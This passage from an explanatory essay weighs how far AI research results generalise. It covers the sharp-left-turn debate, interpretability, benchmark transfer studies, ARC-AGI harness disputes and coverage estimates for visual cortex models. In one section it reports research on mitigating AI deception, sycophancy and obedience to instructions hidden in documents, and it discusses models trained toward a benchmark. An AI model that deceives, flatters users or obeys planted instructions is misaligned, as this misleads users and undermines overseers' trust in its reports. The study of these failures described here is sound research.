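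Soares thought the technique was worth having but saw little connection between it and directing a far more capable system. His colleague Rob Bensinger compared the two tasks to building a safe bridge and building a safe lift, and warned that success with classifiers could create a false sense of progress.

Soares wrote most of his post as dialogues with imaginary versions of the researchers, and acknowledged that he had probably misrepresented some of them. The researcher who wrote most of the alignment appendix to the paper on truthful AI replied that he had never offered truthfulness as a way around the central difficulties. So it is sometimes unclear whether a plan tried and failed to address those difficulties or was never meant to address them.

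The longest reply came from Paul Christiano, who led the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Soares had criticised ARC's plan to train a second system to report what the first one knows, arguing that the first system's concepts might suddenly become unreadable to the second. Christiano answered that researchers should find the hardest concrete difficulties they understand and work on those. They will not foresee every problem, but he expects them to "learn general lessons" from solving the ones they can describe and to apply those lessons later.

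Christiano described how ARC's researchers write down a specific way in which an AI system might become capable beyond its training, such as reasoning through longer chains of logic or learning by trial and error after its release. They then check whether a proposed safety method would still work. If it would not, they add the gap to a list and try to close it or find out why nobody can. Christiano had considered several sources of sudden capability, including a system that improves its own way of thinking. He thought some were real problems but found none that ruled out ARC's approach. He found the sharp left turn too vague to check this way and suspected that its vagueness hid mistakes in the argument.

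Wentworth replied that Christiano was assuming that stating the problem concretely is not the hard part. If it is the hard part, people who work only on difficulties they can already describe may never reach it. Another commenter pointed out the opposite risk, that someone following Wentworth's advice could spend unlimited time trying to state a difficulty that does not exist.

Both risks are real, and success with current systems does little to decide between them. Safety training can work well today whether or not Soares is right that it will fail after a sudden jump in capability. Soares denied that his view predicts much further warning. But a method's present success is not evidence for his view either, so his forecast has to rest on his arguments about how capability grows, including the analogy with evolution. Richard Ngo, one of the researchers he had imagined arguing with, put his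 confidence in Soares's view at perhaps 20%.

According to the more recent essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, researchers still have little evidence to rule out that alignment is a problem on the scale of the Apollo moon programme. This claim is weaker than Soares's and is compatible with steady progress on current systems.

### Interpretability from curves to language

*Interpretability* is the attempt to work out what a neural network is computing by examining its internal parts. In 2020 Nick Cammarata, Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI published a detailed study of curve detectors in InceptionV1, a network that labels photographs. Curve detectors are neurons, or single units of the network, that respond to curved lines at a particular angle, a step beyond the edge-like filters in a network's first layer. The researchers drew artificial curves, rotated them, and measured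 how each neuron's response changed. In a follow-up, they built curve detectors by setting the connections by hand, and these behaved much like the learned ones.

The work on curve detectors thoroughly explained a very small part of one network. The researchers also reported curve detectors in every vision network they had examined closely, so the finding held fairly widely within vision. But language models process text rather than images, and their individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so explaining a model one neuron at a time did not work well.

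In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used a different method to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model. They trained a substitute for parts of the model, with about 30 million units that each tended to represent something more specific than a neuron does. They could then trace which units influenced which others as the model answered a prompt. When they asked it to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated units for Texas, which led to the answer "Austin". When they replaced the activity for Texas with activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step.

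Lindsey and colleagues wrote that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They presented mainly successful cases, and said that even in these they had captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The quarter is a share of the prompts they chose, so it does not estimate how much of the model anyone understands.

The detailed knowledge of curves did not help with language, but later researchers reused the general approach of finding meaningful units, tracing their connections and intervening to check the result. This fits Wentworth's advice to look for work that would help with many possible solutions. A reader of his post suggested that measuring tools almost always do this, and gave the improved magnifying glass in the history of medicine as an example.

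Soares endorses interpretability for a similar reason, but expects it to strengthen some other plan rather than solve alignment itself. He wrote that to solve the hard part, interpretability tools would have to keep working on difficult concepts after the jump in capability. It would also have to be possible for people to direct the system at a chosen goal, and the tools would have to give them enough understanding to do so. The move from vision to language is modest evidence that interpretability can carry over to a new subject. However, both networks learned through the same general kind of training, and the move took years, during which researchers had to replace their units of analysis. The change Soares worries about might leave them much less time.

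### Ten failures chosen in advance

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested how well AI agents could mitigate ten alignment failures that people already know how to measure. These included sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), deception, invented claims and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model for about half an hour at a time. They continued until their results stopped improving, for up to 48 hours.

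The agents tried to raise the model's scores on three to five benchmarks for each failure. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

$$\text{share closed} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{original score}}{\text{perfect score} - \text{original score}}$$

A model that rises from 40% to 70% has closed half of the gap to 100%. The overall score was the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each benchmark. For three benchmarks, this is the cube root of the three shares multiplied together. Shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 have an ordinary average of 0.6 but a geometric mean of 0, so a method could not score well by ignoring one benchmark.

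Scores rose on all ten failures. Chen and colleagues then tested whether the improvements transferred. On an additional benchmark that the agents had never seen, the top method beat the untrained model for every failure. The selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In simulated conversations of up to five turns, designed to provoke the bad behaviour, the trained models did better than the originals in almost every comparison. However, the improvement did not generalise when the agents trained against only one benchmark, so using several measures of each failure seems to have mattered.

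These tests show transfer within each failure. For example, a method for reducing deception also worked on other measures of deception, but this doesn't show that it would reduce a failure outside the ten. In longer runs on two larger models, agents reduced all ten failures together, but they were optimising for all ten. Chen and colleagues also had agents train an early version of Opus 4.8, which approached the released model's alignment scores with only about 2,400 training examples. They cautioned that they had mitigated and measured only the ten failures, so the finding does not directly apply to alignment overall.

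The researchers chose widely studied failures that a model in public use might plausibly show. They considered the work suitable for automation partly because benchmarks could measure success, unlike tasks such as finding information that a model has learned but leaves out of its answers, where human judges may miss an automated researcher's errors. Wentworth's worry about research that merely looks good applies mainly to those harder-to-judge tasks, so the ten successes are weak evidence against it. They are better evidence for Christiano's approach, since the agents made real progress on difficulties that people could describe. However, the experiments do not show that the lessons will apply to other kinds of difficulty.

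The fixes might be valuable even if they stop working on later systems. A commenter on Wentworth's post proposed adding another friend to the drive, the Time Buyer, whose solutions don't solve the hardest version of the problem but delay disaster while Alice works. A method that makes current models less deceptive could do this if their deception would help cause the disaster, and if someone uses the extra time to work on the main difficulty.

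## Tests on material the method was not built for

Chen and colleagues learned something about transfer because they kept back a benchmark that their agents never saw. A *held-out test* uses cases that played no part in building or tuning the method. Those cases can still closely resemble the training material. If someone shuffles 10,000 photographs and sets 2,000 aside, both groups contain the same mixture of objects, lighting and cameras. A good score on the 2,000 then supports a prediction about more photographs of that mixture, but little else.

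The cases a method handles in use usually differ from the cases researchers built it on, a difference called a *distribution shift*. Researchers can also create a shift on purpose and choose its size. Collecting the same kind of material again produces a small shift. Combining familiar parts in new ways, or changing details that should not affect the answer, can produce a larger one. Researchers can also set a different kind of task that people solve with the same ability.

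### A second ImageNet

ImageNet is the photograph collection on which AlexNet beat its rivals in 2012. By 2019, researchers had been comparing models on its standard set of 50,000 test images for years. Whenever a team kept a change because it raised the score, its model became slightly better suited to those particular photographs. Many people suspected that this explained part of the apparent progress.

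In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set by repeating the process used to make the original. They took photographs from Flickr, the source of the originals, and used only uploads from a similar period. Paid workers followed much the same instructions as before to pick the images that showed the right object. The researchers then ran dozens of existing models on the resulting 10,000 photographs, ten for each of 1,000 categories.

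| Model | Original test | New test | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (best on the original test) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

With this many photographs, chance accounts for a difference of only about one percentage point in either direction. The best model's accuracy fell from 96% to 90% under the 2012 contest's rule, which counted a model as correct if any of its five best guesses was right. Recht and colleagues equated that loss with about five years of progress.

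The ranking of the models hardly changed, however. A straight line predicted the new scores well:

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{original accuracy} - 20.2\%$$

A model that was ten points better on the old test was therefore about eleven points better on the new one. If teams had only fitted their models to the old photographs, later improvements should have shrunk on new ones. A year earlier, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018) had found the same pattern with CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures. Accuracy dropped by 4% to 10%, with smaller drops for newer models.

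To find the cause, the researchers split the change in a model's error rate, $L$, into three parts:

$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'})$$

Here $S$ and $S'$ are the old and new test sets, and $D$ and $D'$ are the much larger pools of photographs that each set represents. The first bracket measures how far researchers had fitted their models to the old test images. The last bracket measures the effect of chance in drawing the new images. That effect was small, and the first bracket did not show the expected pattern, so Recht and colleagues attributed most of the drop to the middle bracket, a difference between the two pools. They conceded that repeated use of the old test might have contributed the same few points to every model's drop, an effect their method could not detect.

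The pools could differ because of how people chose the photographs. For each image, the researchers recorded the share of workers who picked it as an example of its category. On a test set whose images had an average share of 93%, the models scored about 2 points higher than on the original test. Their accuracy was 3 points lower than on the original when the average share was 85%, and 12 points lower when it was 73%, the version in the table. The labels were correct in all three sets. Changing one detail of the selection process therefore changed accuracy by 14 points, about the same as the gap between the best and worst networks of this type developed after AlexNet.

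Harder photographs can lower every score without disturbing the ranking. Suppose the difficulty of photographs follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and each model has a skill $s$. In the simplified account that Recht and colleagues offered, accuracy is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. With $\sigma = 1$, raising $\mu$ from 0 to 0.5 takes a model of skill 1.2 from 80% to 69%, and a model of skill 0.8 from 71% to 58%. The better model stays ahead and loses less, as in the experiment. They presented this as a possible mechanism and did not claim that it was the true one.

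In 2020 Logan Engstrom and colleagues found a statistical flaw that explains much of the drop. Only about ten workers had judged each new photograph, so the recorded share who selected it was a rough estimate. An image chosen by seven of ten workers might be chosen by only 60% of a larger group. Flickr searches return many poor matches, so poor images with recorded shares that were too high by chance were more common among the new candidates than in the original collection. The new test was therefore harder than its recorded shares suggested. After the researchers corrected for this, only about 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained.

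The extra difficulty lowered models' scores much more than people's. Vaishaal Shankar and colleagues trained five people to label both sets in the same year, and they did equally well on each, while every model did worse on the new one. The size of the drop also varied between neural networks. In 2021 OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web, matched an older network at 76% on the original test. CLIP scored 70% on the new photographs against the older network's 64%, and 60% against 25% on sketches of the same objects.

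Someone judging progress in 2019 could rely on the old test to rank models, but not to measure how good they were.

### A verb that appears only on its own

Recht and colleagues tried to keep the mixture of photographs the same. A harder problem arises when the training material completely lacks something that matters later. Tsotsos and Luo (2021), in *Probing the Effect of Selection Bias on NN Generalization*, explored this with a thought experiment, without measurements. They imagined a network that sorts Lego bricks on a conveyor belt and has learned its training examples perfectly, but those examples include no red bricks. The network might still count the studs on a red brick correctly, but it has had no chance to learn which bricks to pick when a customer orders red ones. They concluded that a network may be unable to recover a missing colour or viewing angle, and that whether this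 matters depends on how many errors the customer will accept.

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published an experiment of this kind in 2018. They created a small language called SCAN, in which each command translates into a series of actions. For example, "jump twice and walk left" becomes JUMP JUMP LTURN WALK, and "run around left" becomes LTURN RUN repeated four times. The grammar produces exactly 20,910 commands, so Lake and Baroni could list the entire domain, which almost no one who tests a method can do.

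They trained recurrent networks, the standard translation networks of a few years before, and varied only which commands they held back.

| Commands in training | Commands in the test | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| A random 80% | The other 20% | 99.8% |
| Those needing up to 22 actions | Those needing 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" alone, plus everything without it | Longer commands that contain "turn left" | 90.3% |
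| "Jump" alone, plus everything without it | Longer commands that contain "jump" | 1.2% |

With the random split, the training data contained every verb in almost every construction, and the test required the network only to fill small gaps. With "jump" held back, the network was trained on "walk twice", "run twice" and "jump", but failed on "jump twice". It did much better with "turn left". The action LTURN also appears in the translations of commands such as "walk left", so the network was trained on it in many positions, whereas JUMP appeared in training only by itself.

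One objection is that the "jump" test has no logically correct answer. A learner who has heard the word only on its own has no proof that it combines with "twice" the way "walk" does. Lake and Baroni later asked people to translate invented words into rows of coloured circles. Participants combined the words as the grammar required about 80% of the time, so people mostly share the assumption behind the test. SCAN also has no irregular forms or ambiguous words, so success on it is weak evidence about English.

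Within two years, several specially designed networks scored close to 100% on the "jump" test. Some learned grammar and word meanings in separate parts of the network, and others were trained on many versions of the task in which the verbs had swapped meanings. Daniel Furrer and colleagues at Google then tried such designs on a harder test of new combinations, translating questions into database queries, and found no significant improvement. Ordinary networks first trained on large amounts of general text improved on both tests but still made many errors on the harder one.

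Specialised systems solved the test with longer commands too. In 2020 Xinyun Chen and colleagues, and separately Qian Liu and colleagues, reached 100% on it by combining neural networks with explicit symbolic operations. In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google reached 99.7% with a general language model. They gave it 14 worked examples that showed how to split a command into short pieces and translate them in order, reusing each result in the next step. The same model got 16% when its examples showed ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Zhou and colleagues had supplied the plan for breaking the problem up, so the score shows that the model could follow such a plan, but not whether it would have found one itself. In 2023 Lake and Baroni trained a small network on a stream of invented miniature languages. It made very few errors with new verbs but still failed on longer outputs.

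The specialised designs solved SCAN but did little for other tasks, whereas general training on text helped with both, although nobody had aimed it at SCAN. Someone who heard only that researchers had "solved SCAN" would miss this difference.

### School problems with the details changed

Researchers can also look for narrow learning by changing details that a person would ignore. GSM8K is a collection of school mathematics problems published by OpenAI. By 2024 the best models solved about 95% of its test problems, but the problems and their solutions had been on the web since 2021.

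In October 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple created GSM-Symbolic from 100 questions in GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. They turned each question into a template by replacing names and numbers with blanks, added conditions to keep the answers sensible, and generated 50 versions of each. They also made versions with two more calculation steps and versions with an irrelevant remark. In one of the latter, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but several models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

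| Model | 100 original problems | New names and numbers | Two more steps | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 87% | 79% | 42% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 95% | 88% | 63% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 93% | 94% | 77% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the language models of the time could not reason logically and instead imitated steps from their training data. They also pointed out that Gemma 2's best and worst scores on the 50 versions differed by more than 12 points, although only names and numbers had changed.

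In 2025 Desi Ivanova and colleagues replied that chance alone produces a spread of this size. If a model has a 79% chance on each of 100 independent questions, the standard deviation of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.79 \times 0.21}{100}} \approx 4.1 \text{ percentage points}$$

Across 50 such tests, the best and worst scores typically differ by about 4.5 standard deviations, or 18 points. The expected spread is somewhat smaller because some problems are easier than others, but a gap of 12 points is not surprising. Gemma 2's average fall from 87% to 79% is just under two standard deviations, so for a single model it might also be luck. Ivanova and colleagues also noticed that the new versions tended to contain larger numbers, which make the arithmetic harder. A fall therefore need not mean that a model had memorised the originals.

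These criticisms hardly affect the results on problems containing irrelevant remarks, where GPT-4o's score fell by 32 points, many times what chance would produce. A better objection is that schoolbooks rarely mention a number for no reason, so a reader might reasonably suppose that the small kiwis should not be counted. Mirzadeh and colleagues did not give the same problems to people, so their study does not show how often humans make that mistake.

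In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI had people write about a thousand new problems in the style of GSM8K. Some families of models scored several points lower on the new problems than on the originals, which suggests that those models had partly memorised the originals. The leading models' scores fell very little.

Models from 2025 that reason at length before answering were much better at mathematics but could still be distracted. That year Meghana Rajeev and colleagues added unrelated sentences to math problems. One such sentence said that cats sleep for most of their lives. These additions more than doubled the chance of a wrong answer from models such as DeepSeek R1, though their initial error rate was low.

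By 2026, leading models could solve problems far harder than school problems. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credits the company's GPT-5.6 Sol with proving the cycle double cover conjecture, a question about networks of points and lines that had been open for decades. This makes it hard to argue that such a model can only repeat solutions it has seen. The proof is weaker evidence about whether models are easily distracted, since a very capable system can still misread an odd sentence. The kiwi problem is no longer a useful check because so many articles have printed the answer. A fair test of a 2026 model would need newly written problems that people also attempt.

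### From grid puzzles to unfamiliar games

The ARC-AGI tests are an attempt at the largest of these shifts. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the first version in 2019. He wanted each question to depend on a rule that the solver had not practised. In versions 1 and 2, each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, before and after a change. The solver infers the rule and applies it to another grid.

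For instance, the pairs might show closed green rings that gain a yellow centre and broken rings that stay the same. The solver should then fill the closed shapes in the last grid with yellow and leave the broken ones unchanged. An answer is correct only if every square is correct, and the score is the percentage of correct answers.

According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report from the foundation that now runs the tests, two people tried the private puzzles of version 1. They scored 97% and 98% and between them solved every one. Version 2 kept the format but made the rules harder to find. Between two and ten members of the public attempted each puzzle, and at least two solved it. Humans are often said to solve 100% of version 2, but this means only that some people solved each puzzle, and a typical person may score well below 100%.

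To limit memorisation, the foundation reports record scores only on puzzles it has not published. Scores still rose quickly. ARC Prize reported in December 2025 that the best verified commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% on version 2. By July 2026, according to The Decoder, Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% on version 2 and 97.5% on version 1. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had already scored 98% on version 1.

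Version 3, which the foundation released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games on a grid. Nobody tells the player what the controls do or how to win. A player might press a key, see a square move, discover that it cannot pass a red wall, and eventually work out that reaching a certain corner completes the level. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, this requires exploring, building a model of how the game works, setting goals, and planning.

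The scoring also changed in version 3. A player can complete a level and still score badly, because the score compares the number of actions taken with a human baseline. At launch, the foundation divided the baseline by the player's number of actions and squared the result. A player who took 200 actions on a level with a baseline of 100 earned a quarter of the credit, and one who took 1,000 earned 1%. People can solve every game, but OpenAI estimated from the records of play that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

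When ARC-AGI-3 launched, Particle.news' *ARC-AGI-3 Launch Exposes Sharp Gap Between Humans and Top AI Models* listed the preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.37%, GPT-5.4 at 0.26% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.25%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* later reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Scores then rose steeply. In July, on unpublished games and with ARC Prize's standard software, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

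### Two scores for one model

GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% on the same set of games. The difference came from the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the game and controls what it can remember. OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July. That harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again with only a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

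OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the reasoning from earlier moves, and the other summarises older material before the context window fills up. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize then tested Astra with two harnesses. The standard one carries forward only the notes the model saves, while the Provider Adapter has features like those OpenAI had asked for. The rows are settings for how much reasoning the model does.

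| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

The amount of reasoning hardly mattered with the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% using the adapter even with reasoning effort set to none. Most of Astra's difficulty on the standard harness therefore seems to have come from losing its earlier reasoning between moves.

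That article's headline overstates its case, though. With similar settings, GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% on the public games, so Astra itself must account for much of the difference. TNW is right that reports comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% mixed two harnesses. On the same harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a very large rise.

People disagree about which harness is fair. A person playing these games remembers her earlier thoughts, so removing a model's memory puts it at a disadvantage that has little to do with learning new rules. But each company offers different memory features, so scores that depend on them are harder to compare. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the complaint that rivals cannot use the adapter, while TNW points out that any developer can call the features the adapter relies on. Both can be true, because a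 developer can use the features with OpenAI's models while a rival laboratory cannot add them to its own.

The Decoder reports that Chollet accepts such settings as long as developers clearly report them and the cost. The standard harness is better for comparing models, while the adapter better shows what a customer could build with Astra.

Custom harnesses can make the result even harder to interpret, because a harness could in principle contain hints that suit these particular games. According to TNW, Claude Opus 5 cleared every level with a harness that Nvidia built. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* accepts only general-purpose systems, but developers report their own version 3 scores there, on public games that they can study beforehand.

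### Three readings of the rise

The March 2026 results are good evidence that skill at the grid puzzles transferred poorly to the games, which supposedly drew on the same ability to infer rules. Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost mastered the puzzles but could barely score on the games. The two scores are not directly comparable, because the puzzle score is a percentage of correct answers and the game score penalises wasted moves, so a slow player who finished some levels could still score near zero. The harness probably also lowered Gemini's game score, but if better memory had tripled that score, as it did Sol's, the result would still have been only about 1%.

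The rise to 62.7% in under six months is the main evidence for rapid general progress. Astra played games that the foundation had not published, and with the adapter it took fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize found that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking what was happening, and described the result as a step change. The foundation had said at the launch that even a perfect score would not prove that a system had artificial general intelligence (AGI). It still held this view in September, noting that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most situations outside them.

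The remaining possibility is that developers adapted their models to the test. After March, every developer could play the public games, read the records of failed attempts, and write thousands of similar games for training. Scores on secret games would not reveal this. Secrecy prevents a model from memorising particular games, but a model that has practised on many games of the same type will be good at the secret ones too.

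Something like this may have happened with the earlier versions. In late 2025, the foundation noticed that Google's Gemini 3 used the grid puzzles' colour numbering in its reasoning, although the prompt had not mentioned the test or any colours. Its training data had evidently included such puzzles. In terms of the earlier calculation, such training raises the chance that a model without the general ability will succeed, which makes success weaker evidence of that ability.

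"Adaptation" can also refer to how companies report results. TNW quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who use "benchmaxxing" to mean rerunning a test under different conditions until the score improves. This does not explain the 62.7% result, because the foundation ran that test itself on its usual harness.

Other tests showed that Astra had improved in some areas and got worse in others. It scored 61 on a broad index that the company Artificial Analysis was using at the launch, the same as the model it replaced. It did better on long tasks and made up far fewer answers on a knowledge test, but did worse on customer support for banks, scientific programming and reasoning over long texts. The result also depended on the choice of tests. Within days Artificial Analysis had moved to harder ones, and Astra shared first place on the revised index.

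These readings are partly compatible. Gemini 3.1 Pro's skill may have transferred poorly in March, and Astra may have improved through both practice on similar games and better general reasoning. The dispute is over how much each contributed.

Performance on unfamiliar, unrelated tasks would help show how much of Astra's lead over older models on version 3 comes from practice on grid games. OpenAI mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game released after the model's training data ended. This is the right kind of test, but OpenAI chose the example and does not say how many attempts at comparable games failed. An outside group could choose twenty recent games in advance and publish every result. If Astra's lead were as large on those games as on version 3, practice on grid games would explain little of it.

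Testers could also alter the version 3 games in steps. They could change the colours, then replace the square grid with hexagons, then describe the board in words, and finally make some actions fail at random. A model that had learned to discover rules should get gradually worse as the games became harder for people too, while one that depended on the format would fail suddenly at a change that people hardly noticed. This would combine the method of GSM-Symbolic with the human comparison it lacked.

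The first scores on a new format would be informative because developers would have had no time to train their models on it. ARC Prize is considering tests of open-ended innovation for its next version. If Astra did well on the first day, the case for general progress would be much stronger. If it scored near zero and its successors caught up within months, as happened with version 3, it would again be unclear whether the successors had been trained on the format or were simply better. To find out, a developer could train two copies of the same model, only one of them on similar games, and compare their scores on the secret games. Only the companies that build these models can run that experiment, and it would be expensive at full size, but they could start with smaller models.

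## Estimating how much of the domain a result covers

A success rate describes only the cases someone tested. To turn it into a claim about the whole domain, suppose that a slice makes up a share $w$ of the domain. A method succeeds on a fraction $p$ of the slice and on an unknown fraction $q$ of everything else. Then

$$\text{overall success} = wp + (1-w)q$$

If the slice is a tenth of the domain and the method gets 98% of it right, the slice contributes 9.8 percentage points to overall success. The rest of the domain can contribute anywhere from 0 to 90 points, so overall success could lie anywhere between 9.8% and 99.8%. Perfecting the method on the slice would raise both ends of this range by only 0.2 points. The width of the range is $1-w$, where $w$ is the slice's share of the domain, and only evidence about $q$, the success rate on the rest, can narrow it.

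Testing even 20 random cases from outside the slice can narrow the estimate considerably. If the method succeeds on 10 of them, a 95% confidence interval for $q$ runs from about 27% to 73%. Overall success then lies between about 34% and 75%, a range of 41 points instead of 90.

The share $w$ depends on what people count. On a telephone help line, ten common questions might account for 60% of the calls but less than 1% of the distinct questions callers ask. A company deciding how many staff it needs should use the share of calls. Someone judging whether a program could cope with an unusual caller should pay more attention to the share of distinct questions.

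### What sixty cases can show

If a method fails on 5% of cases, the chance that it gets through 60 random cases without a failure is $0.95^{60}$, or about 0.046. Sixty successes in a row therefore give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 5%. Lowering this limit to 1% takes about 300 successes in a row. A single failure among the 60 cases raises the limit from 5% to nearly 8%.

This calculation works only for the population that someone sampled. The 1954 translation demonstration used a little over sixty sentences. A random sample of that size would have supported a strong claim about Russian, but the designers chose the sentences, so the calculation doesn't apply. Sixty random sentences from a chemistry textbook would support a claim about that textbook, but sixty consecutive ones would support a weaker claim, because neighbouring sentences share words and constructions and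 so are not independent tests.

A random sample can also miss rare cases that matter. If one case in a thousand is dangerous, a random sample of 60 will include no dangerous ones about 94% of the time. Testers who care about such cases have to collect them separately.

### Edges in the visual cortex

Neuroscientists have estimated coverage for the *primary visual cortex*, or V1, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. In the late 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel were recording from single neurons in a cat's V1 and getting little response to spots. One neuron fired rapidly when the edge of a glass slide cast a faint moving line. They later found many neurons that responded to edges at a particular angle. According to *Using deep learning to probe the neural code for images*, *simple cells* are sensitive to the exact position of the edge, while *complex cells* tolerate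 a shift.

The usual model of a simple cell is a filter like those in engineers' edge detectors, and the cell fires if the filter's output passes a threshold. The model of a complex cell uses two such filters, one shifted by a quarter of a cycle. If a pattern of stripes is at position $x$, the filters give $A\sin x$ and $A\cos x$. The model squares and adds them:

$$A^2\sin^2 x + A^2\cos^2 x = A^2$$

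The result is the same wherever the stripes are, which is how a complex cell behaves.

In a 2004 book chapter and a 2005 article, Bruno Olshausen and David Field asked how much of V1 existing models covered. Olshausen's slides on the same work, *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?*, show the calculation. He estimated that experimenters missed 5–10% of neurons because their electrical signals were small, 5–10% because they did not respond to the stimuli, and 50–60% because they rarely fired. Allowing for overlap, he called it generous to say that experimenters had adequately sampled 40% of the population. He estimated that models could explain 30–40% of the variation in those neurons' responses. Multiplying 40% by 30–40% gives 12–16%, so about 85% of V1's function remained unexplained.

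Rarely firing neurons account for most of the missing share. Suppose firing rates follow an exponential distribution with a mean of one spike per second, one of the cases that Olshausen considers. Experimenters who notice only neurons that fire faster than the mean will find $e^{-1}$, or 37%, of all the neurons. Those they find will average two spikes per second, so the sample also overstates how often a typical neuron fires.

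Biased sampling was the first of five problems on Olshausen's list:

- Experimenters mostly used bars, spots and striped patterns. Nobody can try everything, since even a patch of 8 by 8 pixels with 64 shades of grey has $2^{384}$ possible versions.
- Researchers had more incentive to show where a theory fitted than where it failed. The division into simple and complex cells might itself partly reflect the use of bars.
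- Recording one neuron at a time leaves out the influence of the others. Even in the layer of V1 where signals from the eyes arrive, those signals supply less than 5% of the excitatory input.
- Responses to natural scenes differed considerably from what the models predicted.

Olshausen's calculation corresponds to setting $w$ at 0.4, $p$ at about 0.35 and $q$ at zero in the bound. Olshausen therefore assumes that the models explain nothing about the neurons that experimenters missed. If the models worked equally well on those neurons, the share explained would be about 35%, and if they explained those neurons completely, it would be 74%. The figure of 85% unexplained is therefore at the pessimistic end of the possible range, even though it relies on an optimistic estimate of 40% for $w$.

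A later survey suggests that $q$ was indeed low. According to Technology Networks' *Nine out of ten visual neurons don't work the way we thought*, researchers at the Allen Institute recorded from 60,000 neurons in the mouse visual cortex and found that fewer than 10% followed the textbook model. About two thirds of the others responded reliably to something, but in more specialised ways than the model predicts. The remaining third did not respond reliably to any stimulus in the experiment. Mice see much less detail than cats or monkeys, so the proportions may differ in those animals.

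### The defence of simple stimuli

Rust and Movshon (2005), in *In praise of artifice*, disagreed with the many researchers who had concluded that they should study V1 with photographs and films. They argued that the models which failed on natural scenes were out of date. Researchers had already used artificial stimuli to find mechanisms that those models lacked, including *gain controls*, which adjust a neuron's response to the brightness or contrast of the scene, and suppression by whatever surrounds the patch the neuron responds to. So an old model may fail on a photograph because it lacks a mechanism that researchers already know about.

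Rust and Movshon objected to photographs because too many features occur together in them. Suppose a neuron fires at pictures of tree trunks. The pictures contain vertical edges, but also bark and long unbroken outlines, and an experimenter can't easily tell which of these the neuron responds to. With artificial stimuli, she can show the edge and the bark separately. They therefore wanted researchers to build models with artificial stimuli and test them on natural ones. They made an exception for neurons in higher areas of the brain, where so little is known that natural images may be the best place to start.

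They also wrote that nobody had found a V1 response to natural stimuli that the updated model failed to capture. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because, as they acknowledged, nobody could yet fit the full model to an individual neuron. Without predictions for individual neurons, the model could hardly be shown to fail, and nobody could measure how much of V1's activity it explained.

Felsen and Dan (2005) argued for natural stimuli in *A natural approach to studying vision*, published in the same issue of the journal, and researchers still disagree. *Broadband visual stimuli improve neuronal representation and sensory perception* calls the conventional simple stimuli inadequate because they cover a very small range of possible features. But *In Praise of Artifice Reloaded* reports that models fitted to large collections of natural images can get basic visual effects wrong, and that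 artificial patterns help correct them.

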